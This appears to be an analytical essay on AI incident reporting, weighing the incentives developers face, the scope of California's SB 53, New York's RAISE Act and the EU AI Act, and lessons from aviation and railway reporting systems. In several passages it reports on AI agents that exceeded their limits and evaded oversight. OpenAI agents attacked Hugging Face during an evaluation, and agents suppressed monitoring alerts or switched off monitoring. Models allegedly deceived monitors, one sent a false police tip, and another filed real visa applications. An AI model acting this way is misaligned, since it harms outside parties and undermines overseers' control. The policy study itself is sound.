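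Managers may also keep quiet about an attack so that they can trade on the information. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne compared managers' share trading in the 30 days after they learned of an attack with their trading in the month before. They found significant trading in the cases that companies withheld. Where state law clearly required a report, managers were less likely to trade on the information before disclosing it. A clear duty to report may therefore help even if the fine is modest, because managers have less discretion to decide that an incident is too small to mention.

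### The rival down the road

Part of what a developer loses by reporting goes to its competitors. Suppose two developers have each suffered a similar theft, and $30 million of the $50 million cost of reporting is business that moves to the other company if only one of them reports. If both report, customers have no reason to switch, and each loses $20 million. The first developer's expected result is then:

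| | Rival reports | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer reports** | Loses $20m | Loses $50m |
| **Developer stays silent** | Gains $9.8m | Loses $20.2m |

The developer does better by staying silent whether or not its rival reports. The rival faces the same figures, so both stay silent, although each would lose slightly less if both reported. A law requiring both to report can solve this if each expects the other to obey it.

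A voluntary system could instead hide the names of the companies that report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports. They warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. But anonymity gives little protection when there are only a few frontier developers. If a report described a theft from "a large American developer", journalists would have only three or four companies to call.

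### Reports as evidence

A useful report explains how the thief got in and which warnings the company missed. Other developers need those details to protect themselves, but they also help anyone who wants to sue the company. Pustozerova and colleagues note that incident reports may inform decisions about liability and that courts may need verifiable evidence from them. A company that expects its report to be used this way will probably ask its lawyers to write it, and they will keep it short.

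Other developers have watched what happened after OpenAI took responsibility, on 21 July 2026, for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all related material (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California served it with a subpoena at the start of October, as it was revealing more incidents (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded documents on security incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, and the agency also planned to make executives testify (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026).

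California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and used the company's own publications against it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general cited OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and a research report published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

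The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's disclosure to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These incidents weren't misuse or theft, but a developer with 80 unreported thefts of access would have much the same reason to worry about reporting them.

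Staying silent about the Hugging Face attack would not necessarily have been better for OpenAI. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI took responsibility, according to Fortune (2026), so OpenAI's role was already likely to come out. California also accuses OpenAI of being too secretive. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Silence can also lead to a lawsuit. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not reporting a school attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

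The deterrent to reporting is strongest for incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. A developer that finds one can see that a rival's voluntary disclosures ended up in a lawsuit, but not how many other companies stayed silent and faced no penalty.

### The reward for not looking

A legal duty to report usually starts when the company discovers the incident, which gives companies a reason not to look, and a larger penalty can strengthen that reason. With the $600 million penalty from the first table, a developer that looks for a theft and finds one will report it, at a cost of $50 million plus the cost of the search. If it never looks, it can't break the duty and risks only the $100 million loss from exposure, or $20 million on average, so not looking is cheaper.

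With a confidential channel and the original $1 million penalty, looking and reporting would cost the developer $5 million plus the cost of the search. Looking would then leave the developer better off if the search cost less than $15 million. Confidentiality can therefore encourage developers to look for break-ins where a penalty discourages them. The comparison leaves out the benefit of finding a break-in early, when the developer may be able to stop it.

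Arnold and Llerena also note that if a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). NPR reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Nobody has shown that OpenAI omitted this monitoring to avoid a reporting duty, and its later search uncovered further incidents. But a reporting deadline that started at discovery would have given the company no reason to find the attack sooner.

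A law can require a minimum level of monitoring, or it can start the reporting deadline when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident. The second rule is likely to cause long arguments about what "reasonably careful" means. Minimum monitoring is easier to check, because an inspector can ask whether the company kept its access records and whether anyone looked at them.

### Why governments find it easier

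States report to the nuclear database although they face no penalty for silence. One likely reason is that reporting does them little harm. A stolen density gauge usually belongs to a private firm, so the government that reports it admits no fault of its own. The government has no customers to lose, and the public sees only totals. Reporting may also benefit the government, because another country's police could find the gauge.

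Governments are more likely to stay silent, as companies often do, when the loss is their own. Russia has never acknowledged losing the uranium that police seized in Bulgaria, France and Moldova, and the United States usually keeps quiet about missing military material.

A developer that reports the theft of its model weights admits its own failure, as a state does when it reports material missing from its own weapons plant. A national AI office would find reporting easier because the loss would be someone else's, as when a government reports a company's missing radioactive gauge. The office might therefore share reports with other countries voluntarily, as nuclear points of contact do, even if developers reported to it only when the law required them to.

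### What the remedies cost

**Confidentiality** helps only if reports don't leak. Suppose a confidential report costs $5 million, but the cost returns to $50 million if it leaks. Reporting remains cheaper than silence until the chance of a leak exceeds about one in three. The experts who advised Pustozerova and colleagues worried about leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself. A developer with a private channel may also publish less, leaving the public with less information. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with invaluable analysis of the Hugging Face attack, which was possible only because the facts were public. A confidential report shouldn't excuse the developer from telling the victims.

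Who receives the reports also matters. The FTC's chairman also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body that in October announced an industry-wide duty to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. A developer might hesitate to confide in a body co-led by the head of an agency that was investigating its industry. The IAEA avoided some of this difficulty in 2003 by moving the nuclear database out of the department that inspects states.

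Restricting **access to others' reports** to companies that take part gives developers something in return. In the first example, that access would have to be worth almost $30 million to outweigh the cost of reporting. The restriction would work better alongside confidentiality. A small developer outside the system might miss a warning it needed, so urgent warnings should go to everyone. A company could file trivial reports just to keep its access. To discourage this, the register could count a quarterly statement of "nothing to report" as taking part, with a penalty if the company knew it was false.

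**Whistleblower protection** makes hidden incidents more likely to come out. A panel advising California's governor recommended extending the state's protections to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Contractors can be important, since a member of the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview reportedly worked for one. Outside auditors may be less willing to report a developer, because they want its business. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

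A company that fears whistleblowers may tell fewer of its staff about the next incident. OpenAI told all its staff about an incident in 2023, but another company might tell only six people, which would make the weakness harder to fix. Whistleblowers can also be wrong, or reveal details that help the next thief. The law could give the strongest protection to reports sent to the register, where officials can check them before anyone else sees them.

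**Penalties** should apply to hiding an incident rather than to having one. A fine for the theft itself would raise R and make silence more attractive. Even a fine for concealment needs to be paired with a duty to monitor for incidents. Otherwise, developers will have the reason described above not to look for them.

**A safe harbour** reduces R by promising to limit or rule out officials' use of a report against the company that sent it. The American aviation regulator offers pilots a limited version. The objection is that it shields wrongdoing. A developer could ignore a known weakness for a year, have its weights stolen, file a report the next day and escape the consequences.

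A safe harbour can protect a company's report without protecting the conduct it describes. Prosecutors could still use server logs, emails and witnesses, and the safe harbour could exclude deliberate offences, false reports and anything the company sends after an investigation has begun. OpenAI gave California its figure of more than 80 incidents when the state was already investigating, so a safe harbour that excluded such late reports would not have covered it.

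This reply is weaker for AI than it sounds, because the developer usually holds most of the evidence. A report would tell prosecutors which logs to demand, so the developer would still run some risk by reporting unless the promise also covered those logs. But if it did, a developer could keep prosecutors and victims from using its whole archive by mentioning it in a report. The better choice is to keep the report itself out of court and leave the logs available to prosecutors and victims. Reporting would then cost more than the $5 million in the example, but the cost only has to fall below $20.2 million.

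## Mandatory reporting: what the AI laws require

A penalty for not reporting only works if the law requires a report. The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 require reports, but the American ones define a reportable incident so narrowly that few of the thefts and misuse cases described so far would qualify.

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. All three laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena point out that they define the term identically.

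The EU AI Act imposes two duties to report a "serious incident". Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives more detail.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 and the code | EU, Article 73 |
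|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers (more than 10²⁶ training operations) | Frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
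| Content | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a summary | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response, root cause | A first report, which may be incomplete, then a full one |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office | National authorities; the AI Office for some providers |
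| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines under national law |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | Postponed with the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |

California's duty applies to anyone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws. Cloud providers, victims and companies that only adapt someone else's model have no duty to report. The fine applies only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking the fine.

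The European penalty is much larger. At 3% of revenue, it would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to report, reporting was cheaper than silence only if the penalty exceeded $150 million. No American state's penalty is close to that amount, but the EU's reaches it for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

Few other countries have anything comparable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions, two of them from the EU, with both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it. The survey also notes that, since a 2026 EU change, some providers report directly to the AI Office instead of through a member state, with the same deadlines as before.

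Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has filed a report in California. The statute exempts these reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) doesn't have to start publishing annual anonymized totals until 2027. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a state portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. No fine for failing to report under any of these laws is publicly known.

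SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections either. ARI, an American advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is fair, because California has nothing like the licence records from which Alabama learned that the two density gauges were missing.

### Theft counts only if someone is hurt

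The first of California's four categories of critical safety incident covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, as well as changing them or copying them out, but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a complete copy of its best model on an outsider's server therefore doesn't have to report the theft under this category unless it has killed or injured someone.

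None of the other categories covers an ordinary theft of weights. The second covers catastrophic harm, which can include more than $1 billion in damage to tangible or intangible property. The loss of weights worth $2 billion almost certainly doesn't qualify by itself, because the harm must arise from something the model does, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. The statute also excludes any fall in the value of the company's shares. The remaining two categories concern models that escape control or deceive their developer.

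Suppose a developer discovers on 10 March that someone has copied its model weights. In August a criminal uses the copy to attack a hospital's network, and the attack injures a patient. On 20 October the police trace the attack to the stolen model and tell the developer. The developer discovers a critical safety incident only at that point, so its report is due on 4 November, 239 days after it discovered the theft. Even then, its lawyers could argue about whether the injury "resulted" from the theft or from the later crime.

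SB 53's whistleblower section has a second, wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it damages property, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. But this definition only determines which employees are protected (those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents), not what they may disclose. SB 53 protects their disclosures only if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A developer that conceals a theft with no injuries hasn't broken the reporting duty, so an engineer who wanted to reveal it would have to rely on the second ground or on California's general whistleblower law.

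There is one indirect route to mandatory theft reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, and they can be fined for not following it. The law doesn't require them to promise in the framework that they will tell the authorities about any theft, but if a developer did, the attorney general could enforce the promise.

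The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a better definition of a reportable incident than the final law. It covered the theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them and their accidental release, as long as the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives the threshold for critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the final version adopted California's definition instead. The change gave developers a single definition for both states but removed the clause that would have required them to report such a theft to New York.

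By contrast, developers that sign the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. The code expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. In the example above, the report would be due on 15 March.

The legal basis for that deadline is weak, however. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists the EU AI Act among the laws that define an incident by harm that has already happened. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and a developer that hasn't signed could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident under the Act if it has caused no harm. The EU could settle this by adding theft to the Act's definition of a serious incident.

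### Misuse counts only on a vast scale

For misuse by a customer, the second category is usually the only one that matters. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true, and an event must pass two tests. A single incident must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

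- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight,
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fraud ring that used a model to take $5,000 from each of 10,000 people would steal $50 million, a twentieth of the financial threshold, and a court might treat each fraud as a separate incident. Even if the ring stole twenty times as much, the case would probably fail the second test because the criminals would be supervising the model. The more closely criminals direct the model, the less likely the developer is to have to report them.

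SB 53's 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already belong to one of the four categories of critical safety incident. A developer that sees a customer planning a shooting may have good reasons to call the police, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

Most of the earlier cases would have fallen outside California's definition, even if the law had existed at the time:

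| Case | Why California would not have required a report |
|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | The model was far too small, and the leak caused no known injury |
| Theft of design details from OpenAI, 2023 | The hacker took no weights |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | No known injury, or damage near $1 billion |
| Access to Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The group used the service; nobody reported that it copied the weights |
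| Alibaba's alleged distillation, 2026 | It involved answers, not weights |

LLaMA was far below California's size threshold. Its largest model had 65 billion weights and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in training. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, or roughly half of one per cent of the threshold.

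The EU's duty is wider here as well, since serious harm to one person's health can trigger it, and the code includes cyberattacks among the breaches with a five-day reporting deadline. GTG-1002 would therefore plausibly be reportable in Europe. A large fraud might qualify as serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't put a figure on "serious".

### The Hugging Face breach

The best test of these laws so far is an incident on 11–13 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. No outsider had misused or stolen a model, and nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

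Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without naming OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. If the incident had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July, both after OpenAI's announcement.

That month, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. This result follows from the four categories.

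**Stolen or altered weights.** Nobody had broken into OpenAI to get at its weights, and the attack caused no known death or injury.

The breach does not meet the definition of catastrophic harm. It was an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

**Loss of control.** This category also requires a death or an injury, so it was not enough that OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense.

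**Deception of the developer** is the only category that doesn't depend on harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena think the first element is uncertain. The agents bypassed restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The second element is easier to judge, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not deception. The third is the hardest to judge, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for harm a little, and this attack fell far short of causing mass casualties.

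This reasoning is persuasive given what was known in July, but the argument about deception has since become somewhat stronger. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted by the Associated Press. That behaviour, like the agents' ability to switch off monitoring, comes closer to the fourth category than the attack on Hugging Face does. A prosecutor would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk.

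California hasn't publicly accused OpenAI of failing to report a critical safety incident. Neither the Associated Press nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions such a claim in the lawsuit. OpenAI's replies in both articles stress its openness since the attack and don't address whether it had a duty to report. The company has little reason to raise the question, since admitting it had a duty would invite a penalty, while denying it would strengthen the case for a wider law.

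California is seeking $2,500 from OpenAI for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000. SB 53 allows five times as much, $1 million, for a single unreported incident. A court may count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI's profits from the disputed practices, so the final sum could be far higher.

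Europe's rules fit the breach better, because the code lists cyberattacks and doesn't require a billion dollars in damage. Its five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 25 July. But one of the two models was unreleased, and the Act regulates models that a company has placed on the European market. OpenAI could have argued that it had to report only the role of the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

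A clear duty to report would have improved the detail of OpenAI's disclosure more than its speed. Arnold and Llerena list what remained unknown after OpenAI's first announcement, including how long the company took to notice the attack, whether similar incidents had happened before, and when it would restart testing. California's form does not require any of this information. The office would have received a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualified and a note that it involved internal use, nearly all of which OpenAI had already published.

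### California's plan for a wider duty

On 18 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations on which four outside experts advised. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and a state power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

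These are proposals, and the legislature could take up bills from 7 December at the earliest. They have a good chance of being taken up, as Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation, but that is not an endorsement of a 48-hour deadline.

Widening the scope of reporting matters more than shortening the deadline. The authorities would usually already know about an incident that injured people or caused a billion dollars in damage, so a shorter deadline for reporting it would rarely make a difference. Whoever drafts the bill will have to decide whether the wider scope includes a theft in which nobody is hurt. The report deals only with catastrophic risk, so ordinary fraud will probably stay outside the reporting duty.

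The starting point of the deadline matters too, because an incident can go undiscovered for months. California's existing 15-day limit runs from the discovery of an incident, although an analysis by the State Assembly described it as running from the incident itself. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company detected this only in late September. It told the police in early October. They complained of a delay of roughly two months, but a 48-hour limit running from discovery would have removed only the last few days of it.

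*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53's first year for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to produce evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. On that view, a narrow definition of an incident does more damage than it seems to. If almost nothing qualifies, the state will have little evidence to learn from, and legislators could take an empty register as a sign that the industry is safe.

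### Washington asks without a law

Congress has not passed a law on AI incident reporting. In early August 2026 the White House showed AI companies the final version of a framework for overseeing the most powerful models, but didn't let them photograph it. People familiar with the framework told Curi that it contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, even though the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier.

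The government changed course after one of Anthropic's models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form, submitted 20 incomplete applications to the real State Department site instead. Anthropic reported the incident itself. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the demand in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

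The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A developer that ignored it would risk the government's displeasure, which may be a strong deterrent only for a company that sells to the government.

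The task force has since put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting, and it has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations. The deadline is therefore 1 February 2027. Mandatory reporting with a penalty for noncompliance would probably still need an act of Congress.

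Federal agencies have published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition than California's. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set, even if no outsider is affected. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, but the definition offers little help with misuse because it excludes attacks directed by a criminal. Theft of model weights would fall under ordinary cybersecurity reporting.

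California could give such guidance legal force. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would violate the California law. But the office would first have to find that the voluntary guidance contains a reporting standard that is strict enough, which is far from certain.

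### The case against a wider duty

The most common objection is cost, which depends on what the report has to contain. A developer can complete California's four items in an afternoon. Lawyers and an investigation are expensive, but a developer needs them after a serious theft whether or not it must report. Arnold and Llerena propose light reports for a wide range of incidents and demanding disclosures for a narrower range. They also suggest periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response. Small developers might still find the work burdensome, and California could keep exempting them from penalties.

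**Over-reporting** is a stronger objection to some definitions of an incident than to others. OpenAI's 80 incidents would be easy to handle, since an official who spent an hour and a half on each would need 120 hours. But OpenAI found them by searching billions of test and training runs. If a law covered every run in which a model ignored a restriction, and this happened once in a million runs, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports.

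Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event changes the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. This standard describes the purpose of reporting well, but companies can't easily apply it because lawyers could disagree about almost every case. Arnold and Llerena recognize this difficulty and want an agency to refine the rules over time. The trigger for theft can be simpler. A developer would have to report if it had good reason to believe that someone copied closed weights without permission. Such cases should be rare enough that over-reporting isn't a serious worry.

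A drawback of a 48-hour deadline is that reports can be premature. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. In August, METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. A report filed within two days would have given the earlier explanation, and officials might have acted on it.

The remedy is to ask for less information at first and more later, as American nuclear regulators do. The EU code also requires follow-up reports. In California, a developer "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. If the legislature shortens the deadline without requiring a second report, the state will get information earlier but may never get a correction.

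A leaked report is more dangerous when the reporting deadline is shorter. Two days after a theft, the developer may not yet have closed the route the thief used, so a leaked description of it would help the next thief. After 15 days, the description is more likely to be out of date. A first notice should therefore leave out the method and give only the date, the model, what the thief took and a phone number for someone who can answer questions.

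## Voluntary reporting: what makes it work

Even a much wider legal duty to report would miss most of the events developers could learn from. Suppose an engineer accidentally posts a login for the company's model weights in public code and deletes it an hour later, before anyone has used it. Nobody outside the company is likely to find out, so a penalty for not reporting gives the engineer little reason to report it. Near misses like this probably far outnumber harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A register will include near misses only if people choose to report them, and civil aviation has half a century of experience in getting people to do so.

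### How a pilot reports a mistake

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA does aeronautical research but has no power over pilots or airlines. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim. They say it succeeded partly because the FAA involved the industry early in the design.

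Suppose a controller clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, and the pilot, distracted, levels off at 10,600. The report then goes through four steps:

1. The pilot describes the mistake on a form and puts a name and phone number on a separate strip. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can also file, and none of them needs an employer's permission.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the pilot with questions.
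3. They return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no record of the name. They also delete the names of other people and companies, and remove or blur dates, times and other details that could identify someone.
4. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The anonymous version goes into a public database.

The stamped strip protects the pilot if the FAA discovers the mistake in its radar records. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, and the finding stays on file, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension. This waiver fails if:

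- the violation was deliberate,
- it involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent,
- the FAA has found the pilot in violation of a rule in the previous five years,
- the pilot filed the report more than ten days after the violation, or after he knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use any other report in enforcement, but the FAA can still use radar recordings and witnesses.

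The FAA's waiver is valuable to pilots only because the agency does suspend licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and American fines for developers are low, so an AI office would have little to waive. Developers have more to fear from lawsuits, which a waiver like the FAA's wouldn't prevent because it would cover only the office's own penalties.

Wei and Heim give other reasons to doubt that the model would transfer well. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details that others would need to learn from an incident. Unions help run one of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. An AI regulator as close to developers as the FAA is to airlines could also become too sympathetic to the companies it oversees.

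Individuals' right to file reports without their employer's consent would transfer better. An engineer could report the login in public code even if the company preferred to keep quiet, provided the law overrode any confidentiality agreement.

### Bird strikes and close calls on the railways

Nobody knows what share of aviation safety incidents is reported to ASRS. Aircraft collisions with birds and other animals are one of the few subjects for which researchers have estimated the share of incidents reported to a voluntary system.

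The 91% estimate mentioned earlier comes from a 2015 study by Richard Dolbeer, a scientist at the US Department of Agriculture. It covers strikes on commercial aircraft at airports certified for passenger flights. Such studies take the strike records that some airports and airlines keep for themselves and check how many of those strikes also appear in the FAA's database.

The 91% figure excludes private flying. According to AINonline (2015) and Aviation Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), the same study estimated that 47% of all strikes were reported in 2009–2013, up from 42% in 2004–2008. Both figures can be right only if reporting was much worse outside commercial aviation.

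By a rough calculation, only about one in eight strikes involving private aircraft was reported, although the database and form were the same as for commercial aircraft. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) attributes 85% of reported strikes in 2024 to commercial aircraft. If the share was similar in the earlier period, 85 of every 100 reports represented about 93 commercial strikes (85 / 0.91). All 100 reports represented about 213 strikes (100 / 0.47), so the other 15 reports represented about 120 strikes involving private aircraft.

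Most of this reporting was voluntary. Broward County's *An Overview*, a page about its wildlife strikes, explains that only air traffic controllers must report strikes. Wei and Heim note that employees of the FAA's air traffic organization supplied 7% of the reports in Dolbeer's study and added details to another 7%. If they supplied the same share of reports for commercial aircraft, coverage without those reports would still have been about 85%.

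Airline crews and airports have good reasons to report bird strikes. A strike is usually nobody's fault, and it often leaves remains that someone on the ground can find. Several people can report the same strike, and in 2024 the FAA received more than one type of report for 16% of strikes. The Smithsonian Institution also identifies the species for reporters, which helps an airport work out what is attracting the birds. Airlines can send reports straight from their own software, and the database can email the airport automatically when a report arrives.

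The number of reports rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 22,372 in 2024. Much of this increase probably reflects better reporting, because the share of strikes that caused damage fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024. The average weight of the birds also fell by 64% between 2000 and 2024, which the FAA takes as a sign that people now report the small birds that rarely do damage. The staff of an AI register could look for the same pattern. If reports doubled while the number of serious cases stayed the same, developers would probably be reporting more minor incidents.

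Dolbeer concluded that mandatory reporting of bird strikes was unnecessary because the FAA had enough reports to follow national trends. Missing one strike in ten hardly changes a trend, but this reasoning doesn't work for thefts of model weights, because the one that goes unreported may be the most dangerous.

The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its voluntary Confidential Close Call Reporting System on ASRS, and NASA receives the reports for both, but participation in the rail system is much lower. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railroad companies (less than 3%) took part, and that some withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. The participating companies' share of railway workers may be higher than 3%.

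Unlike an airline pilot, a railway worker can use the system only if the employer has joined it. The largest freight companies stayed out for years, partly because of disputes over when they could still discipline workers who reported. In March 2023, a month after a train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, they promised to join. An AI channel that required each developer to sign up could have the same problem, since a company with weak security would have the most reason to stay out.

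### Where AI companies share threats now

AI companies already have several voluntary ways to share information about threats. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, opened its AI Incident Sharing service in October 2024. Anyone can send a report, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing it with a group of trusted contributors. The organizations that helped set up the service include Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase, but most are security firms or companies that use AI rather than train frontier models. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the service covers AI systems in general and wasn't designed for agents.

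Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Developers need such a channel because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the Forum as partial infrastructure, with gaps in participation, in the depth of its security work and in day-to-day sharing.

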